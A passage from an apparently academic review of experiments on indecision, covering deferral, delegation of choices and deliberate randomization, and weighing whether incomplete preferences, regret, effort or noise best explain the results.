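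The share of people who pay to defer also depends on the size of the fee, so it does not estimate the share who have gaps in their rankings. Deferring in the headset experiments cost about half a penny on average, which would hardly deter someone who was indifferent. A higher fee would deter indifferent people, but it would also deter undecided people who expected to gain little from waiting.

Another approach removes the value of flexibility by letting people defer a choice without giving them time to learn anything. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design in which people work through lists of choices between lotteries with prizes of $30, $10 and $2, and may defer any choice. If the computer selects a deferred choice for payment, the person must settle it by choosing a lottery that gives both options some chance. Deferring therefore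 makes a decisive person worse off, because they can no longer be sure of getting the option they prefer. But an indifferent person loses nothing by deferring, and a cautious person may defer in order to hedge, since they would want such a lottery anyway.

### Waiting for a clear winner

Psychologists have mostly studied postponement without charging for it. People defer more when they find it hard to choose, especially when the options are close in attractiveness, according to work by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) and Ravi Dhar (1997) cited in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015). Psychologists call this difficulty choice conflict. It may arise when a person has no ranking of two options, but also when the two are tied or one is only slightly better.

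Gerasimou connected deferral to incomplete preferences more precisely in a 2018 model of the rule described earlier, of choosing only an option that is at least as good as everything else on the menu. If ≿ stands for "at least as good as", the options a person would accept from a menu S are

C(S) = {x in S : x ≿ y for every y in S},

and they defer if this set is empty. In the job example, they defer whenever B is on offer alongside A or A+. If a third employer offers a job D = (11, 10), which beats all the others on both counts, they stop deferring and take D.

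The picker can choose any option as long as nothing on the menu is better, whereas a person in Gerasimou's model with the same preferences chooses an option only if they consider it at least as good as every other. This requirement makes their choices consistent. If they take x when y is available, they consider x at least as good as y, so they could take y from another menu containing x only if they considered the two equally good.

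The model also predicts that a person offered only one option will take it, because there is nothing to compare it with. Krijnen and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 1,210 people in two experiments to imagine looking for a flat. Some saw one flat at a very good price of $780 a month. Others saw the same flat and a slightly better located one, which cost $820 in the first experiment and $840 in the second. Both groups could either rent a flat they had seen or wait until they had learned more about other flats.

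In the first experiment, 68 per cent of people chose to wait when offered one flat and 47 per cent when offered two. In the second, the shares were 67 and 55 per cent. Adding a second flat made the choice harder but reduced deferral, whereas deferral should have risen if conflict were its main cause. People were probably waiting for a better flat, rather than because they couldn't rank the flats on offer, and a second flat gave them another chance of finding one they liked.

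Krijnen and colleagues raised the price of the second flat to create more conflict, and more people waited at the higher price. With only one flat available, almost the same share of people waited in both experiments, so a difference between the participants probably does not explain the increase. But the higher price also made the second flat a worse option. If fewer people found it acceptable, the choice was closer to having only one flat, and more people would wait for that reason alone.

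In another experiment, one of the two flats was cheaper and better located. Only three of 300 people chose the inferior flat, so nearly everyone could see which was better, but 43 per cent still preferred to wait. At least in this scenario, most of the deferral remained even when one option was clearly better.

### Why important decisions take longer

Krijnen and colleagues ran these seven experiments mainly to show that people defer a decision because it is important, even when the options are the same. They recruited American participants online. The following table gives the share who said they would defer, with the groups who saw a single flat combined.

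| Imagined decision | Less important version | More important version |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan affecting 3% or 80% of retirement income | 69% | 87% |
| The same plan, with freedom to switch later | 65% | 79% |
| Laptop with or without the right to return it | 21% | 33% |
| Career course, with no cost of waiting | 15% | 28% |
| Career course, with a $20 discount for enrolling now | 11% | 22% |
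| One flat for two months or two years | 58% | 78% |
| Two flats, one better located for $40 more | 40% | 53% |
| Two flats, one better located for $60 more | 51% | 60% |
| Two flats, one better located and cheaper | 40% | 46% |

In these scenarios, people could often hope to gain by waiting. Someone who declined the retirement plan could look up others, and someone who turned down two laptops could try another shop for one of three more, at the risk of finding it sold out. A buyer who cannot return a laptop also has more reason to check the alternatives first, so the higher rate of deferral for irreversible purchases may reflect the value of searching rather than the importance of the choice itself.

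The career-course experiment comes closest to testing whether people defer when waiting would teach them nothing. Participants read that there were three courses, all starting in a year, and that no other information was available. They could enrol now or next month, and half would lose a $20 discount by waiting. People who read that the choice would have a huge impact on their future deferred about twice as often as people who read that it would have almost none. Deferral was 21 per cent without the discount and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

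Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people follow a rule of thumb that important decisions deserve more time. But importance should also make delay more valuable to someone who is undecided and hopes to work out what they want. If the scores in the job example counted for ten times as much, A and B would still be unranked, but settling on a weight would be worth 2.3 points instead of 0.23. A delay that was too expensive for a minor decision would therefore be worth paying for in a major one. Participants who thought choosing a course was more important were also more likely to want to be completely certain which they liked best, though the correlation was only 0.21. A month of reflection might help them become certain even without new facts.

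The experiment in which one flat was both cheaper and better located should help to separate these explanations, since a person who can see which flat is better has less to work out. Importance raised deferral by 6 percentage points there, which was not statistically significant, and Krijnen and colleagues take this as a limit on the rule of thumb. But with about 150 people in each group, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The increases of 9 and 13 points in the experiments with conflicting flats are within that margin of the 6-point result, so importance may have had much the same effect in all three.

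None of the participants gained or lost anything by their answers, even in the discount experiment. Giving up a hypothetical $20 for a hypothetical career is much easier than paying a real fee, so these experiments show what makes people want to postpone a choice but provide little evidence of how much they would pay to do so.

### Letting someone else choose for free

A person who hands a decision over does not have to wait, but they may get something different from what they would have chosen. The other person may choose better, which is a rival explanation for handing a decision over but not for postponing it.

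*Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) reports eight experiments in which people could delegate a choice for free. In one, 366 students received earphones to keep and could either select a pair or ask for the pair the experimenter thought best. Eleven per cent delegated when the choice was between silver earbuds and black headphones, compared with 28 per cent when it was between silver and grey earbuds. Students in a preliminary test had rated the second choice as harder, but most people probably care little whether their earbuds are silver or grey. An indifferent person has no reason to refuse free help, so this result is weak evidence of indecisiveness.

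In one scenario, people imagined joining a health plan and choosing between doctors who differed in office hours, waiting times and home visits. When one doctor was better on the two attributes that people cared about most, 29 per cent asked their current doctor to choose for them. When each doctor was better on one of these attributes, 44 per cent did. The increase is what one would expect from people who had not settled how much extra waiting they would accept for convenient hours. People with complete preferences who found the comparison laborious could also have produced it.

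Effort clearly matters in some cases. Steffel and Williams asked another group of students to imagine deciding whether to have surgery on an injured neck. Some students read about the treatments in plain language, and others read about the same treatments in medical jargon. The jargon raised the share who left the decision to a doctor from 20 to 38 per cent. Rewording the description does not change the trade-off, so it should not make anyone's preferences incomplete. The difference was larger among students who correctly answered all the questions about the scenario, which suggests that the jargon did more than confuse people.

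People also delegate more when they trust the other person's knowledge, but this does not fully explain why they delegate. In a scenario about renting a foreign film, 68 per cent of people delegated to a friend who had seen both films and 42 per cent to a friend who had seen neither. When the films were next to each other in a person's own ranking, 54 per cent delegated to the friend who had seen neither, compared with 30 per cent when the films were six places apart. That friend might still know the person's taste, but this would be true for both pairs of films.

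Steffel and Williams argue that people delegate mainly to avoid regret. They distinguish regret, which involves feeling responsible for a bad choice, from disappointment, which people may feel whatever caused the bad result. In a preliminary study, people imagined disliking an ice cream and rated their own responsibility at 5.9 out of 7 if they had chosen the flavour and 4.5 if they had left the choice to the server. In a later experiment with 823 people, those who found the choice harder expected more regret, and those who expected more regret were keener to delegate.

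But regret seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Steffel and Williams estimated how much of the influence of difficulty on delegation passed through different feelings. On the seven-point scale of willingness to delegate, the part that passed through difficulty alone was between 0.18 and 0.41 points, compared with between 0.003 and 0.04 for the part that passed through difficulty and then regret. People also answered the questions about regret after saying whether they wanted to delegate, so some may have reported feelings that justified their answer.

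Regret and incomplete preferences partly overlap as explanations. Someone who cannot rank two jobs has a particular reason to fear regret, because whichever job they take, the other is better at some weight they consider reasonable. Someone whose weight is settled at 5/9 has no such reason, because at that weight the jobs are equally good. Fear of regret may therefore be why some undecided people ask for help.

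Importance had no clear effect on delegation in the doctor scenario. People who would have to keep their new doctor for a year or pay fees to change delegated no more than when they could change freely. Importance did have a large effect on deferral. Waiting gives people more time to think about a decision, while delegating ends their part in it, so wanting to think longer about important matters is a reason to wait but not to delegate.

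People can avoid a choice by delegating it or by walking away, but they tend to do these in different situations. When 590 people could choose an ice cream, let the server choose or have none, 42 per cent delegated the hard choices and 32 per cent the easy ones. Only 4 or 5 per cent went without, whether the choice was hard or easy. More people went without when they disliked both flavours (9 per cent) than when they liked them (1 per cent). Refusing to choose anything may therefore reflect poor options more than indecision between them.

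### Paying to keep control

Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, reversed the price, charging participants 25 cents to choose for themselves and nothing to hand the choice over. Participants decided how to invest $2 in each of 16 problems. Most problems offered a sure sum and four gambles on a coin toss, some safer than others. Participants could choose an investment or accept the choice of "Pat", an earlier participant who had mostly made the most popular choices. They did not know what Pat had chosen.

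Anyone who pays the 25 cents must want to keep control, but someone who lets Pat choose may only want to save the money. In the first problem, each step to a riskier option raises the average payoff by 25 cents. A person with complete preferences who expected Pat to choose something similar could reasonably decide that choosing for themselves was not worth the fee. This makes the overall rate of delegation hard to interpret, but Dykstra and colleagues also varied what people had to do if they kept control.

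Some participants had already answered all the problems before they heard of Pat. If they kept control, the experimenters used their earlier answer. Others had answered before but had to choose again, and a third group saw the problems for the first time. In a separate experiment, a computer that was equally likely to select any option took Pat's place.

| If participants kept control | Let Pat choose | Let the computer pick at random |
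|---|---|---|
| Their earlier answer counted | 31% | 21% |
| They had to choose again | 46% | 36% |
| They had to choose for the first time | 55% | 36% |

In the 2022 version of the paper, Dykstra and colleagues argue that people give up control more readily when they are less settled on what they would choose. Experience with the problems accounts for 9 of the 24 percentage points between the top and bottom rows for Pat, and not having to choose again accounts for the other 15. Someone with a settled ranking could easily repeat an answer they had just given. Yet 49 per cent of participants who saw a reminder of their earlier answer let Pat choose, compared with 45 per cent of those who did not. Dykstra and colleagues suggest that people did not trust their first answer as a guide to what they should choose the second time.

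*When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper, instead attributes the same percentages to people delegating to avoid the effort of considering the options. Someone with complete preferences could also delegate for this reason, because working out which of five gambles they like best takes effort even if their answer never varies. Both explanations fit the results, so the main comparison is weak evidence about whether people had rankings to consult.

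The additional experiments somewhat limit how much effort can explain. Participants who had to choose again spent about as long on the whole study (17.0 minutes) as those whose earlier answer counted (17.5 minutes). Leaving out the fastest tenth of participants, who might have been most eager to finish, did not change the result. Another experiment made some people state their own choice in every problem, even when they let Pat choose, because the computer might select that problem as one where their own choice had to count. Although delegating did not spare these people from thinking about the options, they still let Pat choose 43 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent among people who could skip the thinking. The opportunity to avoid thinking therefore added 9 percentage points, and the remaining 43 per cent must have had another reason, which may have been the 25 cents.

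Trust in Pat partly explains how often people let Pat choose overall, but not the effect of having to choose. People let Pat choose 17 points less often when they learned that Pat had made the least popular choices. When the computer picked at random, people had no skill to trust and no other person to blame, yet the difference between using an earlier answer and choosing again was still 15 points.

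Incomplete preferences could also produce this difference if people treat their earlier answer as something they already have. Under Bewley's inertia rule, someone who cannot rank their earlier choice against Pat's will keep their own, because saving 25 cents is too small an improvement to make them prefer Pat's. People who have to choose again have no earlier answer to keep, so the saving may be enough to persuade them to accept Pat's choice. An indifferent person would take the 25 cents in either case. However, someone who preferred their earlier choice and disliked choosing again would behave like the undecided person, and Dykstra and colleagues did not ask participants whether they could rank the options.

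Dykstra and colleagues found no robust difference by gender, education, race or political party in how often people gave up control. Only age made a consistent difference, with participants under 33 delegating 4 to 10 points more often than older participants. When the researchers paid another group to predict these results, the group expected women to let Pat choose 11 or 12 points more often than men.

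### Paying someone to call heads or tails

In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) charged people for handing over a choice. In one case, participants chose between two gambles on a fair coin. For example, one gamble might pay more on heads, while the other paid the same amounts with heads and tails reversed. Both gambles gave the same chance of each payoff, so the choice didn't affect participants' prospects and they had no reason to pay to hand it over.

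This was the trivial task. In the simple task, participants chose one of six gambles with different average payoffs and risks, and in the complex task they divided their money among the six. Before the last decision of each type, they could pay to copy one of five earlier participants. The fee was 10p for some people (about 1.5 per cent of average earnings) and £1 for others (about 15 per cent). Both the fee and the investment counted only if the computer selected that type of task for payment.

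The first of two experiments had 589 participants in Britain. Some of them saw how much the five earlier participants had earned, which depended mostly on luck. The table below covers those who saw only ratings of how well the earlier participants had chosen and how much risk they had taken.

| Task | Delegated for 10p | Delegated for £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial: two equivalent gambles | 54% | 44% |
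| Simple: six different gambles | 60% | 41% |
| Complex: dividing money among the six | 71% | 60% |

Nearly half of these people were therefore willing to pay to avoid choosing between two equivalent gambles. Incomplete preferences cannot explain this, because a gamble minus a fee is worse than the same gamble without the fee under every utility function that increases with money, whatever the person's attitude to risk. An experimenter who took any payment to avoid a choice as a sign of an unranked pair would have counted all of these people as undecided.

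Freer and colleagues attribute the result mainly to blame shifting, a term they use broadly for any wish to avoid being the one who decides, including out of fear of regret. After the coin lands, one gamble will have paid more, and someone who chose the other may feel foolish even though they could not have predicted the outcome. People can feel this kind of regret even when they are certain about what they want.

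Freer and colleagues inferred that people delegated to shift blame because the trivial task left little room for other motives, but they did not measure this motive directly in people's decisions. In a survey afterwards, people who described themselves as more inclined to shift blame had delegated somewhat more often, but so had those who described themselves as trusting, outgoing or nervous.

They tested the most obvious rival explanation, that people pay to save time, in a second experiment with 200 people. Participants had to complete the last task themselves before deciding whether to pay to replace their choice with someone else's, so delegating saved no effort and added the work of selecting a person to copy. The rate of delegation was about 7 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A wish to save effort can therefore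 explain only a small part of the payments.

Misplaced trust in skill is harder to dismiss. Among people who saw ratings but not earnings, more than 90 per cent of those who delegated copied someone rated highly for the quality of their choices. Random copying would have produced 60 per cent, because three of the five available people had high ratings. The preference was no weaker or stronger in complex tasks than in simple ones, so some participants may have believed that a good investor could also predict a coin toss. If they only wanted someone to blame, the ratings should have mattered less, although a bad result may be easier to excuse after following a highly rated person.

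Participants also delegated to people who had been lucky. When they saw earnings but not quality ratings, over 90 per cent of delegations went to the two people who had earned the most, both of whom had low ratings. The higher fee also no longer had much effect when earnings were visible. Past earnings ranged from £2.50 to £8.50, and Freer and colleagues suggest that these large differences made even £1 seem minor. But someone who made typical choices could have gained at most about 25p by delegating the simple task at the lower fee and 8p by delegating the complex one.

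Only about a third of participants answered every quiz question correctly at the first attempt, so some may not have understood the task. But this third also delegated often, and Freer and colleagues found no clear link between delegation and the quality of people's own investment choices. Delegation fell by about 9 points between the first and last types of task that people faced. Some of the early delegation may have come from curiosity about an unfamiliar button, and delegation might have kept falling in a longer experiment.

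The comparison between the trivial and simple tasks is the most useful for identifying incomplete preferences. In the simple task, four of the six gambles were each best for some level of risk tolerance, so a person who had not settled how much they disliked risk might be unable to rank them. This could not happen in the trivial task. If people had been paying to avoid choosing between gambles they could not rank, they should have delegated the simple task more often than the trivial one. Across all the groups in the first experiment, they delegated it only about 1 percentage point more often, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

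Some participants may still have been undecided. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants left only about 3 per cent of pairs of simple gambles unranked, so even if every undecided person had paid to delegate, the difference might have been too small to detect. The complex task did raise delegation by 11 points, but it involved the same six gambles and the same trade-off between risk and return. It differed in having sliders and many more possible answers.

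## Randomizing on purpose, and the case for noise

People who cannot rank two options may leave the choice to chance by varying their answers when a question is repeated. If an experimenter asks the same question three times and pays for one answer selected at random, a person who answers A, A and B has a two-thirds chance of getting A. Some of the changing answers that economists usually attribute to error could therefore be deliberate. But people may also randomize when they can rank the options, and they may change their answers without meaning to.

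### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles ten questions about lotteries that paid tokens worth five cents each. Four questions were hard because neither lottery was obviously better. In one, students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56. Three were easy, such as a choice between 85 tokens for certain and a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96. In the other three, one lottery dominated the other, meaning that anyone who wants more money would prefer the dominant lottery, whatever their attitude to risk.

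Students first saw each question three times, scattered among the others and without warning. Later they saw seven of the questions three times in a row, and knew in advance about the repetition. Ninety per cent changed an answer when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent when they came in a row. These totals are high partly because each student had several chances to be inconsistent. On the average hard question, 46 per cent of students changed their answer when the repetitions were far apart and 41 per cent when they came in a row. No more than 6 per cent changed their answer on any of the other questions.

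The students answered the same question three times within seconds, so they still remembered their earlier answers. When the experimenters asked the 52 students who had switched between consecutive repetitions why they had done so, 41 said it was deliberate, six said they had changed their minds and one was indifferent. About 70 per cent of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk.

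Some of these reasons rest on a mistake. One student's reason was "wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options", but only one answer counted for payment, so mixing gives an average payoff between those of the two lotteries. Another wrote that some options "were not clearly better, would give each a try", which sounds more like arbitrary picking than hedging. But confusion is unlikely to explain everything. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one hard question three times, with prizes of up to $45, half of them changed their answer at least once.

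In a fourth scattered repetition of each question, students could also pay one token to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries. Twenty-nine per cent did so at least once. An indifferent student would not pay, and neither would one with fluctuating tastes, because under any single utility function at least one of the lotteries is as good as the toss before the fee. The cautious hedger described earlier might pay, and so might a student who picks arbitrarily among undominated options, since neither lottery beats the toss under every utility function if the fee is small enough. The payments are therefore evidence against indifference and fluctuating tastes as explanations, but they don't show whether the person lacks a ranking, because the hedger has a complete ranking of lotteries.

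The case against fluctuating tastes and noisy deliberation also depends on Agranov and Ortoleva's assumption that neither a student's tastes nor their view of the lotteries changes between consecutive questions. They accept that their test would not be decisive without it. Response times give the assumption some support. Students took a median of seven seconds over the first of three consecutive hard questions and two seconds over each of the others, about the time it takes to move the mouse. They were probably not thinking the question through again, but someone picking arbitrarily would also be quick.

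### Half-accepting an unfair offer

In *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, Ong and Qiu (2023) studied a conflict between money and fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide €20, and the receiver accepts or rejects the proposal. If the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything. A receiver offered €5 may want the money but resent the other player's €15.

The 96 receivers first accepted or rejected each possible offer from nothing to €10. They then used a slider to set each offer's chance of acceptance, in steps of 10 per cent. Finally, for one offer, they stated how much they would pay, up to €2, to have the slider's odds replace their earlier yes or no.

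Ong and Qiu model the receiver as a cautious hedger with two utility functions. If the offer is a euros, the first function values acceptance at a and rejection at zero. The second cares only about equality, and values acceptance at k − γ(20 − 2a) and rejection at k. Only the lower of the two values counts, so the best chance of accepting is

p* = k / [20γ − (2γ − 1)a].

With k = 10 and γ = 1.5, an offer of €5 is worth 5 under the first function and −5 under the second, so accepting scores −5. Rejecting scores 0, its value under the first function. Accepting with probability one half yields 2.5 under both functions, so it scores higher than accepting or rejecting for certain. The best probability of accepting is about 0.42 for an offer of €3 and 0.63 for one of €7, so the receiver gradually becomes more likely to accept as the offer rises.

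The receivers behaved much like this. On average, they randomized for about five of the 11 offers, and 86.5 per cent randomized for at least two. A receiver with a single ordinary utility function would randomize only when indifferent between accepting and rejecting. At €5, 70 per cent of receivers randomized, and the average chance of acceptance was 53 per cent. Of the 47 who had randomized for the offer selected for the payment question, 31 would pay to use their chosen odds. The ten who had chosen odds near one half were the most willing to pay, with a median of 80 cents. Eight of the 47 preferred their original yes or no even when using the odds was free.

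The payments are strong evidence against indifference, and regret is a less likely motive than in choices between gambles, because a receiver knows what accepting and rejecting will bring. But a receiver with settled views might also pay to randomize. They may think that a proposer who keeps €15 deserves to lose some of it, but not all. The ordinary game only lets them punish fully or not at all, while a 50 per cent chance of rejection costs the proposer €7.50 on average. If they think this punishment is fair, they clearly prefer the lottery to either accepting or rejecting outright.

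### Odds that match confidence

If people randomize because they are unsure what they prefer, the odds they choose should track their confidence. Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024), in *Measuring decision confidence*, tested this with 498 people. They compared a lottery paying €9 or €1 at even odds with 13 sure sums from nothing to €10. For each sum, people chose one option, described their confidence in words from "surely" to "unsure", and separately set the odds of getting the lottery. Participants in the second of two experiments also gave their confidence as a percentage, and answered the different kinds of question at least a week apart.

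For the typical person, the correlation between chosen odds and stated confidence was about 0.9. The correlation would be high whatever the reason for randomizing, because anyone who likes money will lower both their confidence in the lottery and the odds they give it as the sure sum rises from nothing to €10. Comparing the levels is a closer test, and on average they matched. People who were 70 per cent confident in choosing the lottery gave it a chance of about 0.7.

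But a person who feels unsure may still have a ranking. Arts and colleagues derive their predictions from two theories. In one, a person has several utility functions that rank the options differently. In the other, the person has one true utility function but doesn't know it, and randomizes to limit the damage from a mistake. Both theories predict probabilities near one half when the options are close.

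A comparison with a more complicated lottery gives some reason to prefer the second theory. This lottery also paid €5 on average but had four possible prizes, and people were unsure over a wider range of sure sums. In the second experiment, the range was about 14 per cent wider when measured by what people said and 5 per cent wider when measured by the odds they chose. Being unsure of one's attitude to risk would not necessarily widen the range. Suppose a person cannot settle on any attitude between ignoring risk and valuing money by its square root. They cannot rank the simple lottery against sums from €4 to €5. For the complicated lottery, the range is slightly narrower, from €4.08 to €5. A person who might be much more averse to risk would have a wider range for the complicated lottery, because it can pay as little as 25 cents. But for moderate attitudes, the extra doubt seems to come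 from working out what the lottery is worth.

### Close choices

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that people sometimes like to randomize when an experimenter offers them a way, but deny that this explains ordinary inconsistency. In their view, people make more errors when the options are close in value, which researchers call a strength-of-preference effect.

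A common model of these errors has the person gather noisy evidence about the options until one is far enough ahead. They keep a running total, X, of the evidence in favour of p over q. Each step adds

α[u(p) − u(q)] + random noise

to this total, and a higher α makes the steps more informative. The person chooses p when X reaches b and q when it reaches −b. If the steps are small and the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, the probability of choosing p is approximately

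1 / {1 + exp(−2αb[u(p) − u(q)])}.

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 2αb. A person who waits for more evidence has a higher b and chooses more reliably but more slowly. Choices between options of similar value take longest and go wrong most often, even though the person has no wish to randomize.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that this also explains the results from Los Angeles. Agranov and Ortoleva had concluded that differences in expected utility could not explain why switching was concentrated on hard questions. But they had selected those questions from a pilot in which people answered them slowly and split almost evenly between the lotteries, both signs that the lotteries were close in value. The lotteries' average payoffs differed by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by 15 to about 60 in the easy ones, so controlling for whether a question is hard removes most of the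 variation in closeness.

To fill the gap, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich seven of the original pairs and 30 new ones, mostly of intermediate difficulty. Each pair appeared four times, scattered among the others. The researchers estimated each student's utility function from 20 further pairs, so that the choices they wanted to explain did not affect the estimates. Students were inconsistent on 50 per cent of the hard pairs, 16 per cent of the new pairs and 1.5 per cent of the easy ones. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between the average utility gap and consistency was 0.71.

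The gap explains much less about individual answers, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in how consistent each student was on each pair. For the seven original pairs, the gap alone accounts for 8 per cent, and adding labels for hard, easy and dominated pairs raises this to 25 per cent. The labels may help because errors rise steeply once two options are very close, which a straight line would capture less well. They may also capture a kind of difficulty that the estimated gap misses.

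A strength-of-preference effect is also compatible with incomplete preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that gaps could explain their results only if preferences were "more incomplete" close to indifference, but having several utility functions naturally produces this pattern. In the job example, an analyst who fits a single weight might estimate 0.5, the middle of the person's range. As the distant employer improves job A, the person remains unable to rank it against B while the two totals at this weight are within 1.8 points of each other. Beyond that, all the weights in the person's range favor the same job. Someone who picks arbitrarily whenever they are undecided will therefore be inconsistent on close pairs and consistent on the rest, even though they never misjudge anything.

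A simple theory of noise has more trouble explaining choices in which one option dominates the other. In Los Angeles, no student changed their answer when choosing between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103, but 45 per cent did on a hard question where the average payoffs differed by a similar amount, 5.5 tokens. In Zurich, only four of the 103 students were inconsistent on the same dominated pair. If the same amount of noise affected every comparison, more students should have been inconsistent on that pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to models in which a person's attitude to risk fluctuates, since more money is better under any attitude. Models of incomplete preferences make the same prediction because every utility function in the set ranks 103 tokens above 98. A noise model might also do so if it allowed for how easy it is to see that 103 is more than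 98.

### Whether people carry out the mixtures they choose

The most direct evidence against deliberate randomization comes from the second part of the Zurich experiment. For each of the 37 pairs of lotteries, students filled an urn with four balls, one of which would determine their lottery. They could assign all four balls to one lottery or mix the two 3:1, 2:2 or 1:3. A student who had answered A, A, A, B in the first part could therefore choose the same 3:1 mixture here.

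Students chose a mixture in 945 of 3,811 cases, about a quarter. If their earlier inconsistency had been an attempt to get that mixture, they should have chosen the options in the same proportions. The proportions matched in only 15 per cent of the 945 cases, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject this explanation of the inconsistency.

This test is too strict, because any mismatch counts as a failure. A student who picked between the two lotteries at random, with equal odds, for each of the four answers would choose each lottery exactly twice only 37.5 per cent of the time. The following table compares the students' answers with those expected if they had drawn each answer independently at the odds they later chose.

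| Mixture chosen | Proportions matched | Expected from random draws | Same lottery all four times | Expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:2 | 13% | 38% | 54% | 13% |
| 3:1 or 1:3 | 16% | 42% | 66% | 32% |
| All mixtures | 15% | 41% | 61% | 25% |

Even by this more lenient standard, the students were not randomizing at the odds they later chose. In 61 per cent of the cases where they asked for a mixture, they had earlier taken the same lottery all four times. In about half of the cases where their answers had varied, they chose an urn with only one kind of ball. Students always chose the urns last, so some whose answers had varied may have made up their minds by then. That would not explain why so many who had been consistent now wanted a mixture.

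The two kinds of behaviour are still related. Students chose a mixture in 51 per cent of the cases where their answers had varied and 19 per cent of those where they had not. Across pairs, the correlation between inconsistency and mixing was 0.97. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute both to closeness in value, which leads people to make more errors and makes letting an urn decide more attractive. Having no ranking of the two options could also explain both, if people pick arbitrarily when they have to answer and choose a mixture when they can. The mismatch therefore counts against the idea that students planned to randomize, but having no ranking could still have affected their choices in other ways.

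Two further experiments recruited participants online. In one, 225 people saw pairs of lotteries and could choose either lottery or a free coin toss. They saw each pair once at full value and once with all the prizes halved. Halving the prizes brought the options closer together in money, and requests for a toss rose from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent. If each of a person's utility functions is a power of money, halving every prize doesn't change how any of the functions ranks the lotteries, so incomplete preferences of this kind would not explain the increase. The smaller difference in money doesn't fully explain it either, because people requested a toss on 8.7 per cent of the easy pairs with halved prizes and 4.7 per cent of the hard pairs at full value, even though the average payoffs were still further apart in the easy pairs. Some people may have taken less care over smaller prizes.

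In the other experiment, participants sometimes had to pay for the toss. On the seven original pairs, 221 people were inconsistent in 32 per cent of cases when they had to choose a lottery themselves. When they could delegate to a coin, they did so 11.9 per cent of the time if it was free, 5.9 per cent if it cost 10p and 3.8 per cent if it cost 30p or 50p. A quarter of participants paid at least once, close to the 29 per cent in Los Angeles, but they rarely did so. Averaged over all four prices, they chose the toss on 7.0 per cent of hard pairs and 5.2 per cent of choices between 98 and 103 points for certain. Someone who wants to hedge has no reason to toss a coin between 98 and 103 points, so much of the tossing was probably careless.

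Participants' accounts also differed from those in Los Angeles. Of the 198 who noticed that questions recurred, 167 had tried to answer consistently, and only ten of the others mentioned something like hedging. Nobody had told them to expect repetitions. Announcing three identical questions in a row may therefore encourage deliberate switching that is rare when the repetitions are scattered. It may also lead people to think the experimenter wants them to vary their answers.

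Outside the laboratory, the announcement is not essential because people may see all the repetitions at once. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2018 study of applicants to German medical schools, who had to submit several ranked lists of universities. Fourteen per cent ranked the universities inconsistently, so their final place depended partly on chance.

### Conflict without difficulty

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, reused the Los Angeles design with 109 students in Rome and ten new pairs of lotteries. Students were inconsistent on 34 per cent of easy pairs and 38 per cent of hard ones when the repetitions were scattered, and on 20 and 27 per cent when they came in a row. Difficulty mattered much less than it had in Los Angeles or Zurich.

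The authors conclude that students were responding to a conflict between noticeable features, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of winning the top prize. One of the easy pairs offered a 37.5 per cent chance of 10 or a 12.5 per cent chance of 30. Both pay 3.75 on average, but the first is more likely to pay something and the second could pay three times as much. A student whose attention moves between these features will change their answer even if the question takes no effort to understand.

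This pair also shows why the result is compatible with a strength-of-preference effect. The average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by 0, 2.5 and 5 in the easy pairs and by 1.25 to 2.5 in the hard ones. These ranges overlap, so there was no reason to expect the sharp contrast seen in the earlier experiments. Manghi and colleagues report that differences in average payoff do not explain the switching, but with only seven pairs without a dominant lottery, it is hard to separate the effects of average payoff, risk and the chances of the best and worst prizes.

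They also treat the fall in inconsistency between the two phases as a measure of unintended noise. Part of the fall comes from the number of questions, because each pair appeared four times when the repetitions were scattered and three times when they came in a row. Someone who takes their less preferred lottery one time in ten in both phases will contradict themselves in 34 per cent of sets of four and 27 per cent of sets of three.

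One would expect an unranked pair to involve a conflict between features, and Halevy and colleagues' comparison of rectangles with squares also suggested this. But the same conflict could produce fluctuating tastes instead of indecisiveness, because shifting attention from one feature to another is like drawing a new weight for each choice.

### A ranking the person knows only imperfectly

A person may also have a complete ranking but know it only imperfectly, like the person earlier whose true weight on interesting work is 0.52. At that weight, B is slightly better than A, and A+ is slightly better than B. Suppose each time they consult their feelings, they get a reading of the weight that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.1. After a reading of 0.5, they can be confident only that the true weight is between about 0.3 and 0.7.

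If they follow the latest reading, they choose A over B whenever that reading is above 5/9, which happens 36 per cent of the time, and they choose A+ over B 58 per cent of the time. They report low confidence, are most inconsistent when the jobs are close, and might accept a coin toss to avoid relying on a poor reading. An undecided person who draws a weight from the range between 0.3 and 0.7 would behave similarly, and would also choose A over B 36 per cent of the time.

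More thought should have different effects under the two explanations. If this person averages 25 separate readings, the standard deviation falls to 0.02. They then choose A over B only 4 per cent of the time and A+ over B 84 per cent of the time. Further readings would move these rates towards 0 and 100 per cent, the choices that follow from 0.52. An undecided person may also settle on a weight, but which one could depend on what they happened to consider first.

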